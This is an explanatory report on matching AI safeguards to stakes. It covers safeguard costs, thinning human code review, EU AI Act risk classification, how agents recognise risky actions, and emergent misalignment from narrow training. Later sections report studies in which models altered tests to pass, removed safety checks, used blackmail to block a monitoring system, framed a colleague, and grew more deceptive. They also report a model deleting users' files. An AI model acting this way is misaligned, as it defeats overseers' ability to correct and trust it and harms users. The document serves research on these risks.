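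Exempting a use takes less knowledge than protecting one properly. Since f and p can't exceed 1, a safeguard that costs more than L can never pass. Anyone sure that a compiler failure costs at most €20,000 can reject the €200,000 safeguard without estimating a probability. For the grid, the decision depends on whether p is above one in 5,000, and the chance of such a rare event is hard to measure.

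Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to this kind of calculation in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Catastrophic risks from AI have neither, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If estimates for the grid ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the safeguard would be worth anything from €10,000 to €10 million. The objection is much weaker for refunds, because companies have years of records about them. The rule is therefore much more useful for identifying uses that don't need a safeguard than for deciding how much protection a dangerous use deserves.

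It can also mislead a company that counts only its own losses. If the grid operator bore a tenth of the cost of a blackout, the safeguard would be worth only €100,000 to the operator, which would not pay €200,000 for it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same problem in the history of steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies competed by cutting safety because other people bore the cost of accidents. They write that this stopped once regulation made the companies bear those costs.

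There are reasonable arguments for using the same safeguards everywhere. A uniform rule is simple, and nobody can put a grid dispatcher in the wrong tier if there is only one tier. But it can be very expensive. Suppose an organization has 99 uses like compiler tuning and one like grid dispatch. Protecting all 100 costs €20 million a year, of which €19.8 million goes to the 99, where it prevents €99,000 of losses. Even if the organization were certain to overlook the dangerous use, leaving all 100 unprotected would raise its expected losses by only about €1.1 million.

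Protecting every use can be the better choice when safeguards are cheap. If a safeguard costs €1,500 per use, giving it to all 99 ordinary uses costs only €49,500 more than the losses it prevents there. Uniform protection is then better than sorting if the chance of overlooking the dangerous use is above about 5%. Whether to sort therefore depends on the cost of covering one more use, which varies widely between safeguards.

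### What safeguards cost

Anthropic has published unusually precise figures on the effects of the filters that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's protections from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised computing costs by 23.7% and caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. A newer version, from January 2026, adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

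Most of the reduction in computing came from checking in two stages. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. If the probe flags an exchange, a stronger classifier examines both the request and the reply. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, since an alarm leads to a closer check rather than a refusal. Running a classifier that read both sides of every exchange had required 50% more computing. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a fortyfold reduction from that baseline.

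This design is both uniform and concentrated, because every exchange gets the cheap check and only the exchanges it flags get the expensive one. Nobody has to decide beforehand which products are dangerous. The design also supports an argument for uniform safeguards beyond simplicity, which is that uses can share fixed costs. A developer builds a filter once, and each further use then adds about 1% to its own computing bill. For a compiler tuner that uses €20,000 of computing a year, that is €200. If the check prevented half the tuner's failures, it would save €1,000 and easily pass the test.

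Other filters may add more overhead. Requests about weapons differ from most of what people ask a chatbot, but an undeserved refund can look exactly like a deserved one. A filter for refunds might need the customer's history and the company's policy, and would probably make more mistakes.

The cost of legal compliance is harder to estimate. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it projected that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, a total of 5% to 9% of the system's price. If the requirements prevented half of all failures, even the maximum of €14,500 would be worth paying whenever the expected loss p · L was above €29,000. But the Commission was forecasting the cost of a draft law, and actual costs may be much higher. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a credible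 concern that existing rules for high-risk AI are too onerous.

Human review is the hardest safeguard to extend, because every additional check takes somebody's time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By April 2026, changes per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total changes had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

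The company made up the difference mostly with automated review, which rose from about 19% of changes to about 84%. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues treat as a sign of substantive review, fell from 39% to 21%. People continued to approve about half of all changes without comment.

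With 3.1 times as many changes, a share of 21% is about two-thirds more commented reviews than before. The typical reviewer wrote about as many as before, roughly three a month, so the lower share doesn't mean that reviewers became lazy. The typical reviewer also approved about twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and AI produced work faster than the company could add reviewers.

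After review became thinner, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This may mean that much of the earlier review was unnecessary, as a supporter of the proposal would expect. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and slow-growing maintenance problems, so the results rule out only a sudden collapse in quality. They also studied only one, very enthusiastic company. They recommend setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance, in effect according to the stakes, which changes can go through without a person looking at them.

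Public code shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may explain it.

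Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that if a person must approve every action an AI system takes, either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. The growth in silent approvals looks a lot like rubber-stamping. A company that requires human review of everything may have a uniform policy on paper but get careful review only where reviewers happen to have time. This is the best practical reason to concentrate human review on high-consequence uses, but it doesn't apply to a filter that adds 1% overhead.

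### Where a machine can check the result

In some fields, people can optimize AI very hard because a computer can reliably reject bad results. The clearest case is formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and another program called a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models. It doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify.

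Formal verification used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs that the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries has certain security properties. The work also exposed bugs that people had missed for years.

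Mathematics offers a more striking example. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof. It contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. No person could review all of that, but readers only need to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's theorem, because the checker verifies the proof itself.

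In the allocation rule, a proof checker is a safeguard with f close to 1 for invalid proofs and a very low cost per attempt. But it can't check whether people asked for the right proof. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the no-crash guarantees for the 123 libraries cover 239 places where test programs feed data into them. They hold for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modeled RISC-V processor running Linux. A library that meets these guarantees can still return the wrong answer.

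The proposal is weaker for treating stakes as the only criterion, because part of a high-stakes task can be safer to optimize than a low-stakes one when its results are easier to check. A grid operator can use software to check whether a dispatch plan keeps every line within its limits and whether the grid would survive the loss of any one plant. An optimizer could search very hard for cheap plans that pass, and the remaining danger would come from events the checks leave out. An advert has lower stakes, but no comparable program can tell whether it misleads people.

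The largest gains from optimizing AI hard may also come in fields where results are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If this gap persists, removing safeguards from uses that are low-stakes but hard to check will gain less than the achievements in mathematics and software suggest. Meta's click-trained model, for instance, raised click rates by 6.7%, a useful gain but far smaller than doing years of expert work in days.

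### Protecting the things that could be harmed

Narayanan and Kapoor would put much more of the protection in the places where harm would occur, rather than on or around the AI system. They call this resilience, meaning the capacity of a society or system to make damage less likely when something goes wrong and to limit it when it happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email. A model asked to write one usually lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference lies in how the sender uses the email. Restricting the model would hinder honest advertisers, and criminals could get around the restriction by splitting their plan into innocent-looking requests. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For companies that deploy AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend established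 engineering methods, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers that stop it when a measurement crosses a set limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument partly supports the proposal, because it favors freedom to use AI widely, with controls placed near where harm could occur. It also eases some of the worry about assigning uses to the wrong tier, since a hospital's backup generator works whatever tier the failed dispatch software was in. But they dislike tiers that cover whole sectors. They note that insurance includes both automated decisions about people's claims and software that merely reads scanned forms. Risk may therefore vary more within a sector than between sectors, so they would want regulators to assess each task.

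They also argue that organizations won't give a system consequential decisions until it has performed reliably on less critical ones, so a system that takes instructions absurdly literally will fail early. Their own account of a hospital tool shows how this can go wrong. The health software company Epic sold a system for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases that doctors had already found. Good results in an easier setting are evidence about a harder one only if the system succeeds for the same reasons in both.

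Critics say AI will produce dangers too quickly for this approach. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) discussed whether AI is a normal technology, and Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say Thompson accepts much of their view of the economy but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify government limits on what companies release. They answer that such limits burden toolmakers instead of wrongdoers and delay the danger by only a few months, until openly available models catch up. A society that relied on the limits alone would then face the danger unprepared.

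They concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their broader optimism is also conditional. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the idea of AI as a normal technology unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems that improve themselves. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were calling resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and arguing that it must become central.

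The neglect of resilience matters for anyone planning to relax safeguards now, because resilience requires money and cooperation from legislatures, agencies, hospitals and utilities. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the US government's record on it underwhelming. A company can remove a safeguard in an afternoon, while a hospital may take years to buy the backup generator it would then need.

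## How reliably low-stakes uses can be recognized

Exempting low-stakes uses saves money only if someone can recognize them beforehand. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from the European Union's AI Act, which makes companies sort their own systems by use. The law bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, requires transparency about others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest almost unregulated. These categories are an imperfect measure of stakes, because a system classed as low-risk may still be able to do great harm. But a company that sorted by stakes alone would face most of the same difficulties, without a legal text to help.

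### What happened when people tried

In 2021, the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. *AI Act* (2023), by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, compared this estimate with a classification of 106 real systems from ordinary company functions such as purchasing, marketing and accounting. Under the draft rules of the time, appliedAI classified 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. It could not classify the other 42 (40%), so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

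The share of unclear cases varied by business function. In marketing and sales, 13 of 14 systems were low-risk, and in human resources 9 of 10 were high-risk. Of the 14 customer-service systems, four were high-risk, six were low-risk and four were unclear. A company that uses AI to write adverts would therefore usually know its risk tier, but one that uses AI for customer service might not.

The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) adds 535 systems that researchers at the University of Kaiserslautern classified in 2023, also under draft rules. Of the 641 systems in total, almost three in ten were classified as high-risk and about one in ten as unclear. If the original 42 doubtful cases are still among the unclear ones, the university's researchers were unsure about only roughly 4% of their systems, compared with 40% for appliedAI. The two groups looked at different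 systems, which may explain part of the gap. Some researchers may also be more willing than others to admit doubt.

In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), the appliedAI Institute later applied the final law to 628 German AI startups and could not classify 69 of them. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 had only transparency duties and 270 were low-risk. The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German startups.

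The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted a startup as high-risk if any of its products was. The startups had 2,451 uses between them, or almost four each. If each high-risk startup had just one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. The institute also left out an exemption in the law that would move some systems to a lower risk tier.

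### How far sorters agree

To classify the startups, the institute had five language models vote on each use, with ties going to the lower-risk label. Two human reviewers then checked the results. The models' label matched the final one for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. The models flagged all 142 startups whose final label was high-risk, along with 55 others. If the final labels are right, these 55 errors are the better kind to make, because relying on the models would have led to some unnecessary safeguards but no missed high-risk startups.

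But the reviewers saw the models' answer and reasoning before giving their own, and the label stood if both reviewers accepted it. If the models and the reviewers all wrongly considered a startup low-risk, the study counted that as agreement. So the 89.6% measures how often the reviewers let the models' answer stand, and the perfect record on high-risk startups means only that the reviewers never moved a startup up into that tier. The calculation also excludes the 69 hardest cases.

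Results are worse in tests where the right answer was fixed beforehand. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an AI system labeled scenarios that the researchers had generated to fit the law's categories. It missed 12% of the high-risk scenarios, and 18% of those it labeled high-risk were not. The scenarios were probably clearer than the average company website.

Experts can disagree too. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts read the documentation of two open-source systems. All five classified a hiring tool as high-risk. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, which would permit the product, one chose prohibited, which would ban it, and one could not tell. Two of the experts commented that the documentation alone did not support the deciding rule, which concerned sorting people by biometric traits. Two systems are far too few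 to show how often experts disagree.

Engineers and product managers will often do the sorting. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire that leads people through the law. They tried it on 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees, and watched 11 of those practitioners classify one of their own systems. Some had trouble with the first question, which asked whether their product was an "AI system". Others did not know whether their product fell under one of 20 EU product laws and needed an outside assessment. Several misread the question about prohibited uses and considered how someone might misuse the product instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong tier.

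The other 67 used the questionnaire alone. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and 9 named the one about product laws. Schnitzer and colleagues give no accuracy rate. Reported difficulty is a poor substitute, because an engineer who knows the term "safety component" from machinery law, which defines it differently, can answer wrongly without noticing any difficulty. People who were unsure sometimes continued with an answer that might be wrong. Participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, yet only 6 of the 67 opened the expert's contact details.

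### Why sorting goes wrong

One reason is that the same software can serve many purposes. The appliedAI Institute gives the example of predictive maintenance, which forecasts when a machine will break down. This may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk on wind turbines that supply the grid. The institute's other example is shift planning. A planner that uses the expected number of customers might be low-risk, but one that uses employees' personal characteristics can easily be high-risk. A developer could turn the first planner into the second by adding a few columns of data, and the company would still call it a shift planner.

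Advertising has a similar boundary. The draft law that appliedAI used listed targeting job adverts as a high-risk use, so a tool that chooses who sees an advert could become high-risk when a customer advertises a job instead of shoes. The developer may never learn of the change.

Missing details cause errors that skill can't prevent. One startup offered software to analyze batteries, and its tier depended on whether the software performed a safety function, which its public description omitted. If a high-stakes product and a low-stakes one have identical descriptions, a sorter who sees only the descriptions has to treat them alike. If he puts such products in the permissive tier with probability q, he misses a share q of the dangerous ones and places unnecessary safeguards on a share 1 − q of the harmless ones. These two error rates add up to 100% whatever q is, so only more information about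 the deployment can reduce both.

Vague terms are another cause. The parts of the draft law on critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety accounted for more than 80% of appliedAI's unclear cases. The employment rules covered systems that "allocate tasks" according to personal traits. One seasoning brand's recipe chatbot learns what customers like and explains tasks such as peeling a pineapple, and appliedAI could not quite rule out that the rules covered it.

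Putting the chatbot in the wrong tier would do little harm. The term "safety component" is more worrying, because the draft treated AI in the electricity supply as high-risk only if it was meant to be one. appliedAI found it unclear what counts as a safety component in a power grid. A dispatch system has the highest stakes of the four deployments considered here, but its maker could plausibly describe it as software for saving fuel rather than as a safety component.

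The law also defines low-risk systems only as those that fit none of the other categories, so anyone who overlooks a category will tend to put systems in too low a risk category.

Companies also have a financial reason to choose the lower tier. The appliedAI Institute cites an estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one high-risk product. The median startup in its study had raised a total of €1.4 million to €2.4 million, depending on the tier, so a low-risk label could save a typical startup roughly 10% to 20% of that total. The institute expected companies to choose the high-risk tier when in doubt, for fear of penalties, but it wrote this in 2023, before they had to choose.

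New York City's law on hiring algorithms gives some idea of what companies do when they decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Since July 2023, the city has required employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent audit of them for race and sex bias every year and publish the results. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs do. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants.

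An employer without an audit may have used no such tool, used one and judged it exempt, or ignored the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the study does not prove that employers under-classified their tools. But nearly all the published audits reported that each group's selection rate was more than 80% of the highest group's rate, a common rule of thumb for fairness. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons why the law did not apply to them.

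### Letting the system judge each action

A company could avoid some of these problems by sorting individual actions by risk instead of whole uses. An AI support agent would answer questions freely but stop to check before it canceled an order or sent a refund. This would work only if AI agents, or the software around them, could recognize the actions that need care.

Older models could identify risks but usually failed to avoid them when acting. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, built 328 risky situations in simulated software. When asked in general terms whether an action was risky, models answered correctly more than 98% of the time. They identified the same risk in a detailed record of events 60% to 88% of the time, but behaved safely in only 5% to 26% of cases when they did the task themselves. Adding a second copy of the model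 to criticize each proposed action raised the rate of safe behavior to between 45% and 80%.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the model should complete one but decline the other or ask for clarification. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Of the tasks they should not have completed, models declined 63% of those that would have changed something and 62% of those that only asked for information, so whether a task would have a lasting effect made almost no difference. Seven models canceled a traveler's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

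Newer models do much better when the information they see contains a sign of the problem. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take irreversible actions, such as canceling a named customer's reservation when two reservations matched the name, and varied what the search tool showed. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead without asking.

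| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents | Three newest Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation only | 79% | 93–100% |

When given a count of two reservations, the newest models always looked up the second one and then held back. When they saw no sign of a second reservation, they nearly always went ahead. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better in that case, because until an agent asks the user a question, it must act equally often in any two situations that look identical to it. A sorter faces the same limit when product descriptions are identical. The note reduced mistakes, but with it the newest models also held back when only one reservation existed.

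The same study shows how this could affect refunds. Zhao and colleagues took a standard test of retail support agents and added a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also checked the customer's street, agents completed tasks at about the same rate as they did without the second customer. A company can add this check without judging how careful its model is.

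Agents can also lose track of a fact they have already seen. In *SEAM* (2026), agents that operate a computer through its screen recognized that they should stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was on the record in front of them. They recognized it in 2% to 14% when they had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, found that several recent models could work out when a harmless-looking step would close off an option, but did so reliably only if reminded at every step.

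Such failures have affected users. The Decoder reports that in a handful of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted people's files when it had full access to their computers, wiping the user's home directory while trying to set up a temporary folder. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI had warned in its documentation that the model could assume actions were permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited them. OpenAI says that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

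Developers could instead label each action in advance so that the agent does not have to judge it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 software tools on a five-level scale of how far their effects can be undone. They could compare 481 of these ratings with hints that came with the tools, and 118 differed. For 20 tools, the hints would have let an agent proceed without approval where the researchers' ratings required it. When Sufi rated a sample again with an AI's help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 were more cautious.

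Many of the differences came from reasonable questions about what counts as undoing an action. For example, deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it, and restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. Whether an action is reversible depends on who else has seen the result and who has the authority to reverse it, although this seems easier to judge than how much harm the action could do.

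### How good the sorting has to be

Sorting does not have to be perfect to be worthwhile. Suppose that a company has put N uses in the permissive group and that a share s of them are really high-stakes. Each of these has an avoidable expected loss A, the quantity written earlier as f · p · L, and safeguards cost c per use. Leaving the group unguarded costs s · N · A in avoidable losses and saves N · c, so it pays as long as

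s < c / A

If safeguards cost €200,000 and A is €1 million, leaving the group unguarded saves money as long as less than 20% of it is misplaced. If A is €100 million, that limit falls to 0.2%.

The German startups give an example of how accurate the sorting must be. The euro amounts are illustrative, and the example treats the legal labels as measures of stakes. Correct sorting would put 417 startups in the permissive group. Missing one in ten of the 142 high-risk startups would add about 14, so roughly 3% of the group would be misplaced, which is well below 20% but far above 0.2%.

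| Avoidable loss per missed startup | Largest share that can be misplaced | High-risk startups that can be missed, out of 142 |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 20% | 104 |
| €10 million | 2% | 8 |
| €100 million | 0.2% | 0 |

If €1 million is at risk in each high-risk startup, the exemption would save money even if a sorter missed nearly three-quarters of them. At €100 million each, it would save money only if the sorter missed none. The AI system in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* missed 12% of high-risk scenarios. At that rate, the exemption would save money in the top row but not in the other two.

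Real losses vary, and a single large one can determine whether safeguards are worth their cost. Suppose that 13 of the 14 missed startups each have an avoidable loss of €1 million and the last has one of €100 million. The total is €113 million, while safeguards for the whole group of 431 would cost about €86 million. Finding that one startup would prevent more loss than finding the other 13 together. A company would therefore do better to focus on ruling out the worst uses than on getting every label right.

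The rule also helps with unclear cases. If the 69 unclassified startups resembled the rest, about a quarter of them would be high-risk. That is above the 20% limit, so even at €1 million per missed startup, guarding all 69 would be cheaper than exempting them. Exempting them would leave about 17 high-risk startups unguarded, which is more than if one in ten of the high-risk startups that the institute could classify were missed.

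For the €1,500 safeguard considered earlier, the limit is only 0.15%, even at €1 million per mistake. A company with 3% of the group misplaced should therefore apply that safeguard to every use, and sort uses only to decide which ones need the expensive safeguards.

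## How training in one domain changes a model's behavior in others

Training a general-purpose model for one use may change how it behaves in others, because the same model writes adverts, answers customers and advises engineers. Rules that sort AI by use are based on the assumption that this doesn't happen.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it computes every answer from them. Let w be the weights, L_A(w) the model's error on one task, such as writing fast code, and L_B(w) its error on another, such as giving medical advice. A training step on the first task moves the weights a little way in the direction that reduces L_A fastest:

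w_new = w − η ∇L_A(w)

where η is the step size. The error on the second task then changes by roughly

−η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on coding also improves the medical advice, and if they point in opposing directions, it makes the advice worse. It has no effect only when the gradients are perpendicular. Different tasks use the same parts of the model, so their gradients don't point in random directions. If they did, they would be almost perpendicular, because the model has billions of weights, and training on one task would have very little effect on unrelated ones.

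Training a model for one use can change its behavior in another only if both uses share the same weights. Writing a new prompt changes no weights, and a company that trains its own copy of a model changes only that copy. The problem arises when a developer trains one model on many tasks and offers it for many uses.

### Wrong answers in one subject

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears in a model after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

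Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect well beyond code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests for advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on one set of answers at a time and asked it 44 questions that might bring out bad behavior. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

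Training on every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are also harder for a reviewer to catch.

The effect depends on how much of the training data is bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers with correct ones, misalignment appeared once wrong answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained six models on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary conversations, and only one became broadly misaligned. A large developer's training data is even more varied, so a small amount of bad advice may do less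 damage than these experiments suggest.

The damage was also easy to reverse. After further training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code again gave almost no misaligned answers on the main test. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But some bad behaviors had not quite returned to their original levels on a wider set of tests, and a developer has to notice the damage before repairing it.

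### Rewarding shortcuts

Few companies would deliberately train a model on wrong advice, but a developer who uses a flawed grader can easily reward cheating by accident.

Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family on the same programming tasks. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. One copy's grader did not detect when the model altered the tests, and that copy eventually cheated about 80% of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat.

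Neither copy gave any misaligned answers on the main test. But the cheating copy became more likely to state answers confidently when it lacked the tools to find them, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. Both behaviors became less common in the copy with the strict grader as training went on. Both copies trained on the same tasks for the same number of steps, so the difference came from the grading.

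Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied a more extreme case by training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests expected wrong answers. The prompt described two ways to cheat, one of which was to end the program before any test could run. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time.

The researchers then averaged ten measures of misaligned behavior. In one test, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for a legal violation. In the five runs where the model learned to cheat, it scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on average across the measures, where higher is worse. The original Llama would score about 0.24, judging from the figures Jose and Stastny give for the score's components. Much of the increase came from a single test, in which the model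 could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Without that test, the average rose only from 0.265 to 0.298.

Telling models during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevented the harm. The models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to. The effects of cheating therefore depended on whether the models were told it was acceptable.

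Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could instill this belief beforehand to protect the model when other people trained it later. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents in which researchers welcomed reward hacking as a way to find flaws in their tests. The model seemed to adopt the belief, and it defended the idea more often than before, even when another model argued against it. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than any of the models not trained on the documents. With the blackmail test excluded, learning to cheat raised its score by 0.134, about four times the increase in the original Llama. Jose and Stastny think the documents changed the model's stated opinion without breaking the link it had already learned between cheating and bad behavior, and may even have strengthened that link.

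Another team had less success with inoculation prompting. In March 2026, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used four open models to try to reproduce an Anthropic study from the previous year. The models readily learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. In the prompted runs that the researchers list as their worst, misalignment averaged between 4% and 6.4%, mostly from the blackmail and framing tests. Permission to cheat did not clearly help, and on those two tests the highest rates of misalignment occurred in models that had been given it.

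The failure to replicate is limited evidence because Golechha and colleagues tried each prompt in only one run of a small model. They also penalized the model for drifting from its starting version, and their later runs suggested that this penalty may itself reduce misalignment. Still, a developer who plans to rely on inoculation prompting should test it on their own model.

### How much models differ

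These studies are hard to compare because they use different models, training data and tests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to remove some of those differences. They trained eight open models on each of 13 data sets that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of bad behavior with 3,202 test items. For each data set, they left out test items on its subject, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

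For each behavior, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. Average shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Deception rose most consistently, increasing in every model, though only negligibly in Qwen3.8-27B, and showing the largest shift for nine of the 13 data sets.

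The formula can make a modest change look large when the starting rate is high. Gemma-4-31B had a deception shift of 0.425, but it already gave deceptive answers on about 70% of these deliberately difficult items, so its rate rose by only about 13 percentage points.

For 12 of the 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same requests paired with benign answers. The table compares the average shifts for four of the behaviors.

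| Behavior | After harmful answers | After benign answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Making up facts | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Agreeing with users' errors | 0.127 | 0.000 |

The benign answers made deception somewhat less common but otherwise had almost no effect. The settings and requests were the same in both cases, so the harm came from the content of the answers.

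The exact numbers are uncertain for several reasons. AI models graded the answers, and on deception they agreed only moderately with the single human grader (0.44 for one model and 0.36 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers trained each model only once per data set, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, which may explain part of its high score. Qwen3.8-27B may have escaped the effect because the training method reached a smaller part of it than of the other models, owing to its unusual design.

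A common shortcut is to ask a model eight open-ended questions and report how many answers are misaligned. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average, but had a discrimination shift of 0.18. Models trained on wrong mathematics also scored zero, but had a deception shift of 0.31. The o3-mini model that learned to cheat had also passed its main test. A company that checks a retrained model with a few general questions could easily miss these changes.

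### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's original training data. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

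Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text. When a developer rewards bad car advice, the easiest change to the weights may be to strengthen a character who would give such advice. That character would also give bad advice about money, such as suggesting a bank robbery. If so, the gradients for bad car advice and bad money advice share a component that strengthens this character, which would explain why they are not close to perpendicular.

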